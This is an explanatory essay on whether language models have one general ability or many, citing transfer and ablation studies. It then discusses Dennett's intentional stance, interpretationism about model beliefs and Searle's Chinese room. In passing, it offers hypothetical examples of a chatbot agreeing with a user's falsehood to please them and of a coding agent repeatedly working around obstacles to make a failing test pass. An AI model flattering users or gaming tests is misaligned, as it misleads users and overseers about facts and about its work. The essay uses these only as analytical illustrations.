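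*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a test of the theory on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them tested twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies made greater gains in abstract reasoning, and people who reasoned better made greater gains in vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the result in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Theories based on a general factor do not predict this pattern. But the researchers did not change either ability themselves, so something they didn't measure, such as good schooling, could have contributed to both gains.

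### Why language models' scores might correlate

Any of these explanations could apply to language models, but the way models are trained may provide another. Developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer suggests that this could produce correlated scores without any shared mechanism. Text that every model has seen equally often cannot explain why some models do better than others. But a developer who collects more text usually gets more mathematics, law and computer code, so the model's scores in all three rise.

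Similarly, larger networks may do better on most tests because their additional parameters give them room for more separate skills. A large library tends to have more books than a small one on both chemistry and law, even though a chemistry book is no help with law.

Developers also choose what to improve. They know which benchmarks their customers and competitors look at, and they can work on all of them at once. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two worlds we might be living in. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and each takes completely different work to improve, but developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things.

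Suppose that in the contingent world, a million dollars raises one ability of the developer's choice by 10 points. Three developers spend 3, 6 and 9 million dollars, divided equally between mathematics, coding and vision, and their models score 10, 20 and 30 on all three. In the deep world, each million raises the single ability, and with it every score, by 3.3 points, whatever it is spent on. The same three budgets then give the same scores, so the scores can't show which world the developers are in. A developer could find out by spending 3 million on mathematics alone. The model would score 30 on mathematics and 0 on the rest in the contingent world, but 10 on everything in the deep world.

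Real developers don't divide their efforts quite equally, and Burnham looked for traces of this in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only just larger than expected by chance, according to parallel analysis. Its weights were positive on tests of computer use and office work, and negative on tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics.

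The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham thinks this reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding and other practical work, which did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He counts it as a little evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak because the component is barely distinguishable from noise and the companies differ in many other ways.

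Burnham suggests checking whether scores on an unusual new benchmark follow the general component, since a developer could not have prepared for it. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual for it.

### What an intervention could show

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by changing one model and comparing its scores before and after. If scores depend on a single ability, training that improves mathematics by raising that ability should also improve every other score, and damaging that ability should lower them all. If there are many separate abilities, researchers should be able to improve or damage one without affecting the others.

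Thomson's theory predicts something in between, with a gain on one task spreading to another according to how much the two have in common. In the example with 100 elements, training that raised each of one test's 50 elements by one point would add 50 points to that test and about 25 to the other.

Damage that impairs every ability is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it might seem. Cutting the power to a building stops both the lifts and the lights, even though they work differently. Similarly, a language model that can no longer produce readable sentences will fail every test. Selective damage is more informative, particularly when one kind impairs ability A but not B and another impairs B but not A. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation, and it suggests that A and B depend at least partly on different parts of the system.

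### Training on one kind of task

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models trained to reason. Many did well in mathematics but had not improved elsewhere. Because the models differed in size, data and design, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, in which they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways.

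In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to reproduce solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions, and the training made it more likely to produce the kind that ended in the right answer. These are some of the percentage scores before and after (the supervised copy is the one that learned from long, step-by-step solutions):

| Benchmark | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
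|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The supervised copy gained 39 points in competition mathematics but lost 30 in common sense and 27 in following instructions. That could not happen if a single ability determined all of these scores. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every benchmark in the table, as we would expect in the deep world, but by very different amounts. It gained 43 points in competition mathematics, 11 in programming, 3 in medicine and 1 in following instructions.

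Huan and colleagues' transfer index divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. Using relative gains gives a lot of weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. For the reinforcement-learning copy, planning accounts for about 87% of the total relative gain on the four other reasoning benchmarks, because the planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. All the trained copies improved by a similar amount on planning, including one that improved much less in mathematics. The original model may have been better at planning than its score suggested, and training may mainly have taught it how to answer test questions.

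Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning draws out abilities a model already has. Huan and colleagues found that it changed the model's choice of words much less than supervised training did. In mathematics, the words that changed most were connectives such as "But" and "So", which people use when they check or continue an argument. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) cites a finding that even misleading rewards can improve a model's mathematics. If reinforcement learning does draw out existing abilities, a gain in science after mathematical training could mean that the model now reasons at greater length about what it already knew, not that it has learned a more general skill.

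The benefits of reinforcement learning also vary from model to model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same mathematical training moved the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 in opposite directions on many other tasks. Adding programming problems improved Qwen3's programming but did not improve its scores on all tasks. Supervised training had mixed effects on Qwen3 and made Gemma-3 worse at everything outside mathematics.

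Training on other subjects helps with some kinds of task much more than others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* reports that models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on those tasks. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that mathematics, programming and science are more common in the text that models first learn from, so models already have more knowledge of them for later training to draw out.

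*When Domains Interact* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on science raised its GPQA score by 27 points, from 9.6% to 36.9%, and training on mathematics raised it by 9, from 10.7% to 19.6%. If the questions had their usual four options, random guessing would have scored 25%, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The gain from mathematics may therefore not reflect any improvement in science. Training on mathematics also raised the logic score by 9 points, although the paper describes logic as largely unaffected by training on other subjects.

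*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports the most surprising transfer, using automatically generated puzzles. Models trained only on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though they remained poor at the games themselves. Training on logic improved performance on pattern recognition by 13.3% and on problems about networks of connected points by 9.1%. The paper suggests that games and algebra both require keeping track of several constraints at once. That would fit Thomson's theory, but a model that barely improved at games may instead have learned something simpler, such as working more carefully or presenting its answers in the right format.

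### Damaging parts of a network

Researchers can switch off part of a network by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and test what the network can still do. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such an experiment on six models, with tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers found neurons (the individual units of a network) that mattered for one task, switched them off and measured the loss on tasks from the same domain and other domains.

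Removing neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% within a domain and by much less outside it. For formal reasoning, the losses were 32.0% within the domain and 3.0% outside. For social reasoning, they were much smaller but still selective, at 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside.

The researchers also found a double dissociation. After losing language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly kept their ability to reason. After losing neurons for physical reasoning, they wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. These results are hard to reconcile with a single ability behind every score. But they don't show that a model consists entirely of separate modules, because the researchers looked for neurons that particular tasks needed, and the rest of the network could still do work that all the tasks share.

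Some impairments appear only after much wider damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes lesions that imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Each lesion disables one or more attention heads, the components of a network that combine information from different words. One lesion in the model Pythia-6.9B disabled 578 heads, and 558 of them were necessary for the impairment. In the 50 lesions with more than one head, no single head was enough to cause the impairment. Restoring almost any one of the heads removed the impairment, largely because the method trimmed each lesion until it was only just big enough.

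Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, altered whole networks slightly instead of removing parts. A layer's weights amplify some patterns of input more than others, and numbers called singular values measure how much. Luan and colleagues replaced each singular value $s$ with

$$s' = \bar{s}\left(\frac{s}{\bar{s}}\right)^{1+\alpha},$$

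where $\bar{s}$ is the geometric mean of the layer's singular values. A positive $\alpha$ exaggerates the differences between them and a negative $\alpha$ reduces them. With $\alpha = 0.2$, singular values of 1 and 4 become 0.87 and 4.59.

They tested five models on 118 tasks and some separate benchmarks. Setting $\alpha$ to −0.15, a small change, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school arithmetic from 32.4% to 55.1%, but lowered its average on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, from 44.7% to 32.1%. The model was told to answer the arithmetic questions without showing its reasoning, but the length limit left room for some working, so the altered model may have scored higher simply because it followed that instruction less closely.

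Stronger positive changes had a more general effect. At $\alpha = 0.2$, Llama 3.1 8B did worse on all four groups of tasks, though its losses ranged from 2 to 16 points. Luan and colleagues tried to explain the score changes in all five models through three abilities: factual knowledge, language understanding and deduction. All three declined under strong positive changes, but together they accounted for only 26% of the variation in score changes across the 118 tasks. The largest gains come from the best of nine settings for each model and task, so some are probably luck.

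### One ability or many

The results best fit many partly overlapping abilities. Training in mathematics often helps with programming and science, which completely separate abilities cannot explain. But it does little for some other tasks, and damage to formal reasoning leaves most other abilities nearly intact, which a single ability cannot explain. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the overlap comes from shared components, as Thomson thought, or from abilities that helped each other develop.

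These experiments all start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so they can't show how its abilities first developed. Burnham points out that early language models, trained only to predict fairly unselected text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks at once, which looked more like the deep world. Perhaps this first stage of training improves almost everything together, while later training improves particular skills. To find out, researchers would have to train many models from scratch, leave a different subject out of the text each time, and measure what else each model failed to learn.

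## Dennett's intentional stance as a test for beliefs

Training a network on mathematics, or switching off some of its neurons, can show how its abilities depend on each other, but not whether it believes any of its answers. Daniel Dennett thought we could tell whether a system has beliefs without looking inside it, by taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what the system does by treating it as a rational agent. He held that if these predictions are reliable, the system has beliefs.

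### One chess program, three predictions

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the method with a chess-playing computer. Suppose an opponent has just attacked the computer's queen with a pawn and wants to predict the computer's reply.

From the *physical stance*, the opponent would start with the machine's physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the electrical effects of the last move through every component until the machine printed its answer. This would work in principle, but the machine has far too many components for anyone to do it. People mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, for example to predict that the computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

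From the *design stance*, the opponent would ignore what the parts are made of and assume that each one works as designed. Suppose the program examines every sequence of two moves and picks the one that leaves it with the most valuable pieces. Anyone with a copy of the program could predict its move by doing the same sums. The prediction would fail if a component burned out.

From the *intentional stance*, the opponent asks what a rational player would do, assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Losing a queen to a pawn is usually a disaster, so the computer will probably move the queen. The opponent can predict this without understanding the wiring or the program, but has to assume that the program is good at chess as well as in working order. If a trap takes three moves to close, a program that looks only two moves ahead will walk into it. An opponent using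 the design stance would predict this blunder, but one using the intentional stance would not, at least until they learned how few moves ahead the program looks.

Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Large language models are harder still to predict this way, since nobody wrote their abilities into them. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that attributing beliefs to a program can be useful even when we can simulate it, because doing so can give us general statements about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations would give. Anyone with a copy of a chatbot can run it on a question to see its answer, but the hypothesis that it takes the user for a beginner predicts something about its answers to hundreds of questions that nobody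 has asked yet.

### Assigning beliefs and desires

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains how to predict a system's behavior using the intentional stance. We first decide to treat the system as a rational agent. We then work out which beliefs it *ought* to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

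As a first rule, we assume that a system believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Someone who watched a man load a gun knows that it is loaded, but probably doesn't know how many people in the room wear glasses. They could easily have counted, but had no interest in the number. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually depends on true ones. A man may falsely believe that Jones is in Paris because he correctly believes that Jones's wife told him so. We also assume that people have basic desires, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and that they want anything they believe will help them get these. We begin by assuming that a person is perfectly rational and lower our estimate when they make mistakes.

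Dennett illustrates the power of the strategy with a telephone call. We hear Mrs Gardner say that her caller is bringing the boss home within the hour and should pick up some wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle but knows nothing of beliefs or desires makes the same prediction, but he has to work out the car's path through every junction on the way. Our success would look like magic to him, because we heard one side of a phone call and ignored nearly everything he had to calculate.

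According to Dennett, the Martian has missed something objective. The driver could have taken another road or bought the wine in another shop, and the particles would have moved differently, but two people would still have arrived with a bottle. We capture what these possibilities have in common by saying what the driver believes and wants.

Dennett concludes that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, over a wide range of situations, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On his view, having a particular belief means being a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. Dennett had been more cautious in 1971, when he wrote that calling something an intentional system did not mean that it really had beliefs, and that we could equally well attribute "belief-analogues"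 to the chess computer, since our predictions would be the same.

Even under the stronger claim, whether a system has beliefs does not depend on the observer. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well the stance predicts the system's behavior is a matter of fact.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used printed rectangles of dots to explain why successful prediction should make a belief real. Each rectangle has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, forming stripes. He then had a program change some of the dots at random. Recording the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can instead describe the stripes and list the nine exceptions. Each exception's position is a number up to 900, which takes 10 bits, so the exceptions take 90 bits, and the stripes take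 a few more. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if there is a description shorter than the full record, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

Listing the exceptions one by one stops saving space at 90 wrong dots, or 10%, but better codes exist. If the program changes each dot independently with probability $q$, the best code needs an average of about

$$900\,\big[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big]$$

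bits for the exceptions. That is 73 bits when $q$ is 1%, 730 when it is 25%, and the full 900 when it is 50%. So the stripes are still a real pattern when a quarter of the dots are wrong, and they disappear when half are, even though the printing began with stripes.

We can apply the same test to a chess program. Suppose it has 32 legal moves on each of its 40 turns. Recording each move takes 5 bits, or 200 bits for the game. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the program wants to win, predicts that it will choose one of the four most sensible moves, and is right nine times out of ten. A code with short labels for sensible moves and long ones for the rest then needs an average of 2.75 bits per move, or 110 bits for the game. (We also have to describe what makes a move sensible, but only once for any number of games.) If the program chose its moves at random, it would pick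 a sensible one only one time in eight, and the same code would take about 295 bits, which is more than the 200 needed without the prediction.

In these terms, an attribution that predicts well is a compact description of behaviour, which can be useful even when we already know all the physics. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell turns or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are, and otherwise turns or stays off. The rule is fully known and involves no chance. Yet a large enough arrangement of cells can do anything a computer can do, including play chess, though that might take about ten trillion cells. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or we could work out White's best move and expect the arrangement to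 play it.

### Whether beliefs are a useful fiction

A fiction can also help people make predictions. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, where he describes an emerging consensus among interpretationists. On that view, beliefs strictly speaking don't exist, but we can't do without talking about them. If Dennett agrees, then saying that a chess program has beliefs seems to be convenient but false.

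Dennett replies by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find an object's centre of gravity by cutting it open, since it is only a point we define by how the object's mass is distributed. But the object tips over when that point is no longer above its base. Dennett calls his position a mild realism, because beliefs are as real as the patterns we use them to describe.

He also argues that false systems of prediction don't have this kind of success. Astrologers have made money by selling the patterns they see in human affairs, but never by betting on them. Beliefs can also explain differences that physical descriptions would miss. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by can read English and so come to believe that lunch is free. The sign's colour and typeface matter much less.

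Unlike Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if they corresponded to structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett expected some version of this idea to prove correct for people, but he thought it was a separate hypothesis that needed its own evidence. Behaviour can be orderly even when the mechanism that causes it is not. The shape of a bird's wing, for example, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing in the bird represents those principles.

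Here the two philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. If believing something means having a certain kind of inner state, then being able to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a believer is at most evidence that it has beliefs. This is why Ned Block's imagined machine Blockhead, which looks up every reply in a stored table, is a challenge to Dennett. Dennett thought that a system's internal workings mattered in practice, because the number of possible situations grows so fast that only an efficient system of internal representation could cope with them. He didn't think that what the system was made of mattered in itself. Searle denied that running a program could ever be enough for a mind. Dennett (1987) argued against him in *Fast Thinking* that the right program could be enough if it ran fast enough to deal with the world.

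*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test that falls between these positions. The test is how difficult it is to translate a system's physical states faithfully into the pattern we claim to see. If the pattern is really there, a short program can do the translation. This would rule out some contrived interpretations. For example, we could match a rock's vibrations to the moves of a famous chess game with a long enough list of arbitrary rules, but all the information about the game would be in the list.

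### Thermostats and lecterns

Another worry is that almost everything will turn out to have beliefs. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does.

Dennett answers that this interpretation gives us no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and we chose its beliefs to fit. This matters because attributing beliefs and desires should give us a shorter description of behaviour. "It doesn't move" completely describes the lectern's behaviour, and adding a belief and a desire only makes the description longer.

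McCarthy thought we could legitimately attribute exactly three beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also attributed to the thermostat the goal that the room should be OK. He did not think it understood what "too cold" means or had any opinion about whether the heating was on.

McCarthy thought that the beliefs we attribute to a system should be fairly consistent, change sensibly with new information and lead to actions that serve the system's goals. We should also attribute only as many as we need to account for its behaviour, which means none for a stone. He distinguished attributions that are *legitimate*, because they express the same information about a machine as they would about a person, from attributions that are *useful*. Attributing beliefs to a single thermostat is hardly useful, because "it turns the heat on a degree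 below the setting and off a degree above" is just as short and more informative. It is more useful for thermostats in general, which have the same three beliefs whatever mechanism they use to measure temperature.

McCarthy's house once became too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause turned out to be a stuck valve, but the two hypotheses helped him decide what to check.

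Dennett also accepts thermostats as a minimal case, though he thinks even McCarthy's short list gives them too much. The same device would control the water level in a tank if we connected it to a float and a pump instead of a thermometer and a boiler, so nothing inside it makes its states about heat. If we gave it a camera to spot people shivering, a way to learn that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would soon be very hard to find another job it could do without changes to its internal organisation. Dennett says we can then credit it with beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He sees no sharp line between the thermostat and us.

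The objection is right that Dennett's theory allows very simple believers. Whether this refutes the theory depends on how much we mean by calling something a believer. In Dennett's sense, saying that a machine has three beliefs about the temperature is a modest claim that doesn't imply the machine is conscious or that we owe it anything.

### Rival interpretations

Two interpretations may tie for the most predictive. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella, attributing somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Suppose they each make 100 predictions about her. They agree on 80 of these, and are both right about 70. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right about 10, so both score 80%. If there is no pattern in which predictions each gets right that either could use to improve, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them has described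 Ella's real beliefs.

The philosopher Donald Davidson considered this harmless. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett disagrees, because the two scales never lead to conflicting predictions about the weather, whereas Brown and Jones can disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will take her own life.

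McCarthy did not expect this to happen often. He compared interpreting a system to solving a cryptogram, a message in which other symbols replace the letters. We can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two except in very short messages. When several interpretations are reasonably good, he suggested attributing only the beliefs they share. We would then credit Ella with the many ordinary beliefs on which Brown and Jones agree and leave the rest open.

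A chatbot that agrees with a user who says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon seems to be a case of this kind. It may believe the claim, or it may know better and want to please the user. Both interpretations fit the conversation, but they lead to different predictions about what the chatbot will answer when nobody has expressed a view. Asking more questions will settle many apparent ties in this way, but Dennett claims that some might remain however many we ask.

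### The interpretationist case for language models

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies interpretationism to language models. On the view that models are like libraries, they pass on what people have written, and their words have meaning only because ours do. This view is hard to maintain when a model invents a name. If a user describes a new species of beetle and the model names it and then discusses it, the name refers to the beetle, although no person has used that name. One explanation is that the model intended to use the name for that beetle.

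The intentional stance can still apply to a model even if we could also explain its words by its calculations. A chess-playing arrangement in the Game of Life has a complete physical explanation too, but thinking about chess is still the best way to predict what it will do. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* concludes only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

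How much the invented names should raise someone's confidence that language models have beliefs depends on their credence in interpretationism. Suppose they give interpretationism a 30% chance of being true, and think the probability that language models have beliefs is 50% if it is true and 20% if it is false. Their overall probability is then 29%. If the invented names raise the 50% to 80% and change nothing else, the overall probability rises to only 38%.

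*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adds a key requirement for attributing beliefs and desires, which is that the system has robust dispositions to act. It considers these dispositions under both interpretationism and representationalism, the view that beliefs are internal representations of a certain kind. A model that answers questions about chess but never pursues a plan gives us much less to predict than one that plays whole games. The systems of 2024 offered limited evidence about such dispositions. Today's models use tools to work on long tasks, so we can test the stance against far more of their behaviour.

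*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also discusses the objection that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things its words are about. Dennett's thermostat shows why this matters to an interpretationist, since its states could be about heat or water depending on what we connected it to. A language model's sentences are much harder to reinterpret, because any meaning we gave "boiler" would have to fit everything the model writes about fuel, pipes, plumbers and winter. This greatly narrows the possible interpretations, but it doesn't settle which particular boiler a sentence is about. For people, that depends partly on which boiler they have had contact with, and the same could be true of a model that controls a heating system.

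Other philosophers accept the predictions but disagree about what to conclude. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have made an interpretationist case for attributing beliefs and desires to systems like ChatGPT. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the bolder view that language models have a full range of mental states, including understanding. David Chalmers makes a weaker claim, that a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief. This leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, much as Dennett did in 1971. Beliefs and quasi-beliefs are equally useful for predicting a chatbot, but the difference matters for questions that depend on whether the system has a mind, such as whether frustrating its desires can harm it.

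### The network, the conversation or the character

When we interpret a person's behavior, it is clear whose behavior it is, but with a chatbot there are several candidates. One is the network with its fixed weights, which may be producing thousands of conversations at once. Another is a single conversation, which has its own history and may contain facts that appear in no other. A third is the character the model is playing in that conversation.

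Suppose a user asks a model to play a sailor who thinks the Earth is flat. If we attribute that belief to the sailor, we can predict that he will refuse to sail too far west. But if we attribute it to the network, we will wrongly expect the network to give bad advice in another conversation to someone planning a flight. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue that a chatbot is playing a part, even when that part is a helpful assistant, and that words such as "believes" and "wants" apply to the part.

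"Role Play with Large Language Models" uses a game of twenty questions to show a difference between a chatbot and a person. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has chosen one and answers questions about it. A chatbot may play a character who says the same thing and answers each question consistently, even though no object has been chosen. If we regenerate its final reply, it may reveal a different object that fits all the same answers.

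This is less of a problem for Dennett than it may seem. He already held that in some cases of confusion or self-deception there is no fact about what a person believes, and we can say the same about the chatbot's object. His test also suggests that we should attribute each belief to whichever candidate shortens the description most. The belief that Paris is the capital of France helps us predict nearly every conversation, so we should attribute it to the network. The belief that the Earth is flat helps us predict only one character, so we should attribute it to that character. If a user mentions their name halfway through a conversation, the belief about their name belongs to that conversation.

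How many beliefs belong to the network then depends on how much its characters differ. If developers have trained a model to answer as the same assistant almost everywhere, it will have many beliefs and preferences that hold across conversations. Saying that these belong only to the character makes little difference to our predictions, just as it would for an actor who never left the stage.

### Whether the predictions succeed

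Interpretationism makes it an empirical question whether a model has a particular belief. GPT-6 Astra's answers to two of the picture questions described earlier show that a model can have a belief about one thing and none about another. It gave the same wrong answer about the library shelf three times, so we can attribute a false belief to it and predict that it will repeat that answer. But its three counts of the rings were far apart. No single belief about the number of rings predicts those counts, so by Dennett's test it had none, although each count alone looked like a statement of belief. Three answers are very few, and a proper test would reword the questions and ask about related things, such as whether the shelf is full.

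Desires should also form a coherent set. If a system's preferences run in a cycle, attributing goals to it will tell us little about its choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a set of values that would account for the choices. In outline, they gave each outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

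$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. With average values of 3 and 1 and spreads of 1, the model should choose $x$ about 92% of the time. More capable models fitted this description better, and their choices contained fewer cycles.

Dennett's test requires this kind of compression, in which a few hundred values stand in for tens of thousands of possible choices. But a compact description of a model's answers may depend on how the researchers asked the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models expressed in surveys changed when the questions were presented differently.

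Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the researchers average over both orders, it will appear indifferent between all outcomes, although we could predict every answer from the order alone. The rule "it picks the first option" then describes the model better than any set of desires, and it belongs to the design stance. Real models are less extreme, so some of the variation in their answers may reflect preferences and some may reflect wording. To find out how much reflects each, researchers could estimate a model's values with one set of wordings and use them to predict its choices under another.

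The format can also produce stated preferences that are more exact than any underlying ones. Dennett gives the example of a customer who orders baked beans and hears the waiter ask, "How many?" People who have to put their desires into words often commit to something more specific than they wanted. Similarly, a model that must choose between two outcomes has to name one even if it has no stable preference between them.

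What a model does over a long task is better evidence of its goals than what it says it would choose. If a coding agent repeatedly finds different ways around obstacles to make a failing test pass, attributing that goal to it predicts quite different-looking actions, as with the driver who could have bought the wine in any shop. If it stops trying as soon as someone rewords the instructions, the goal we attributed was too general. We can't assume that either result extends beyond that goal and setting, because a language model's capabilities are uneven and its predictability may be too.

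### How readily people attribute minds

People adopt the intentional stance far more often than they test it. Dennett recalls an electrician telling him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking another path. The advice protected his water pump, and neither of them thought lightning had a mind.

Surveys have measured this tendency. For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi and colleagues showed people photographs of a childlike robot and asked them to choose between a mechanical explanation of its behaviour and one in terms of what it thought or wanted. On average, people leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanation, but they preferred the mental one for some scenes. For *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 US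 adults. About two thirds attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT, and people who used it more often attributed more.

Even for an interpretationist, these figures are not evidence that robots or chatbots have beliefs, because they measure how many people are inclined to make such attributions, while Dennett's test depends on whether the attributions lead to successful predictions. Colombatto and Fleming also asked about conscious experience, which a system might lack even if we could predict everything it did from its beliefs and desires. Frequent users may attribute more to ChatGPT because they have found that treating it as an agent works, or because its fluent conversation makes it seem like a person. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask frequent and occasional users to predict what a chatbot will do in unfamiliar situations, and check whether those who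 attribute more to it predict its behaviour better.

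## Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI, and the Chinese room

John Searle thought a computer could behave exactly like someone who understands and still understand nothing, so even perfect predictions would not have persuaded him that a chatbot has beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) tried to prove his view by imagining that he did a computer's work by hand.

Searle argued against *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. A psychologist who writes a program, for example, has to state a theory precisely enough to test it.

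### Why strong AI is not a level of ability

Later writers often used "strong AI" to mean something else. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), Ray Kurzweil used it for machine intelligence "with the full range of human intelligence". He estimated that this would take 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and expected hardware that fast to cost $1,000 by about 2020. Strong AI in this sense is a point on a scale that starts with narrow AI, so a machine can be near it or far from it.

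Searle's strong AI is a thesis about what makes something a mind, and its truth doesn't depend on what machines can do. Suppose a machine matches people at every task. Strong AI is true if running its program is enough to make it understand. Strong AI is false if the machine understands nothing, or if it understands only because its chips share some physical property with neurons. The machine's test scores are the same in all three cases. A very limited program could test the thesis equally well, and the one Searle discussed could do little more than answer questions about simple stories.

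Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories well in English, less well in French, even less in German and not at all in Chinese. But he held that the computer, like his car, understood nothing. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) denied that the computer was partway to understanding, like a football team that reaches the 40-yard line but not the goal, and wrote that "It is not playing that game."

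### The room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. If we ask people whether he ate it, they say no, although the story doesn't mention it. The program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

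Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and they treat the symbols he hands back as answers.

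In time the programmers write such good rules, and Searle follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. He passes the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in a typed conversation. The people outside also ask him questions in English, which he answers as he normally would. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English.

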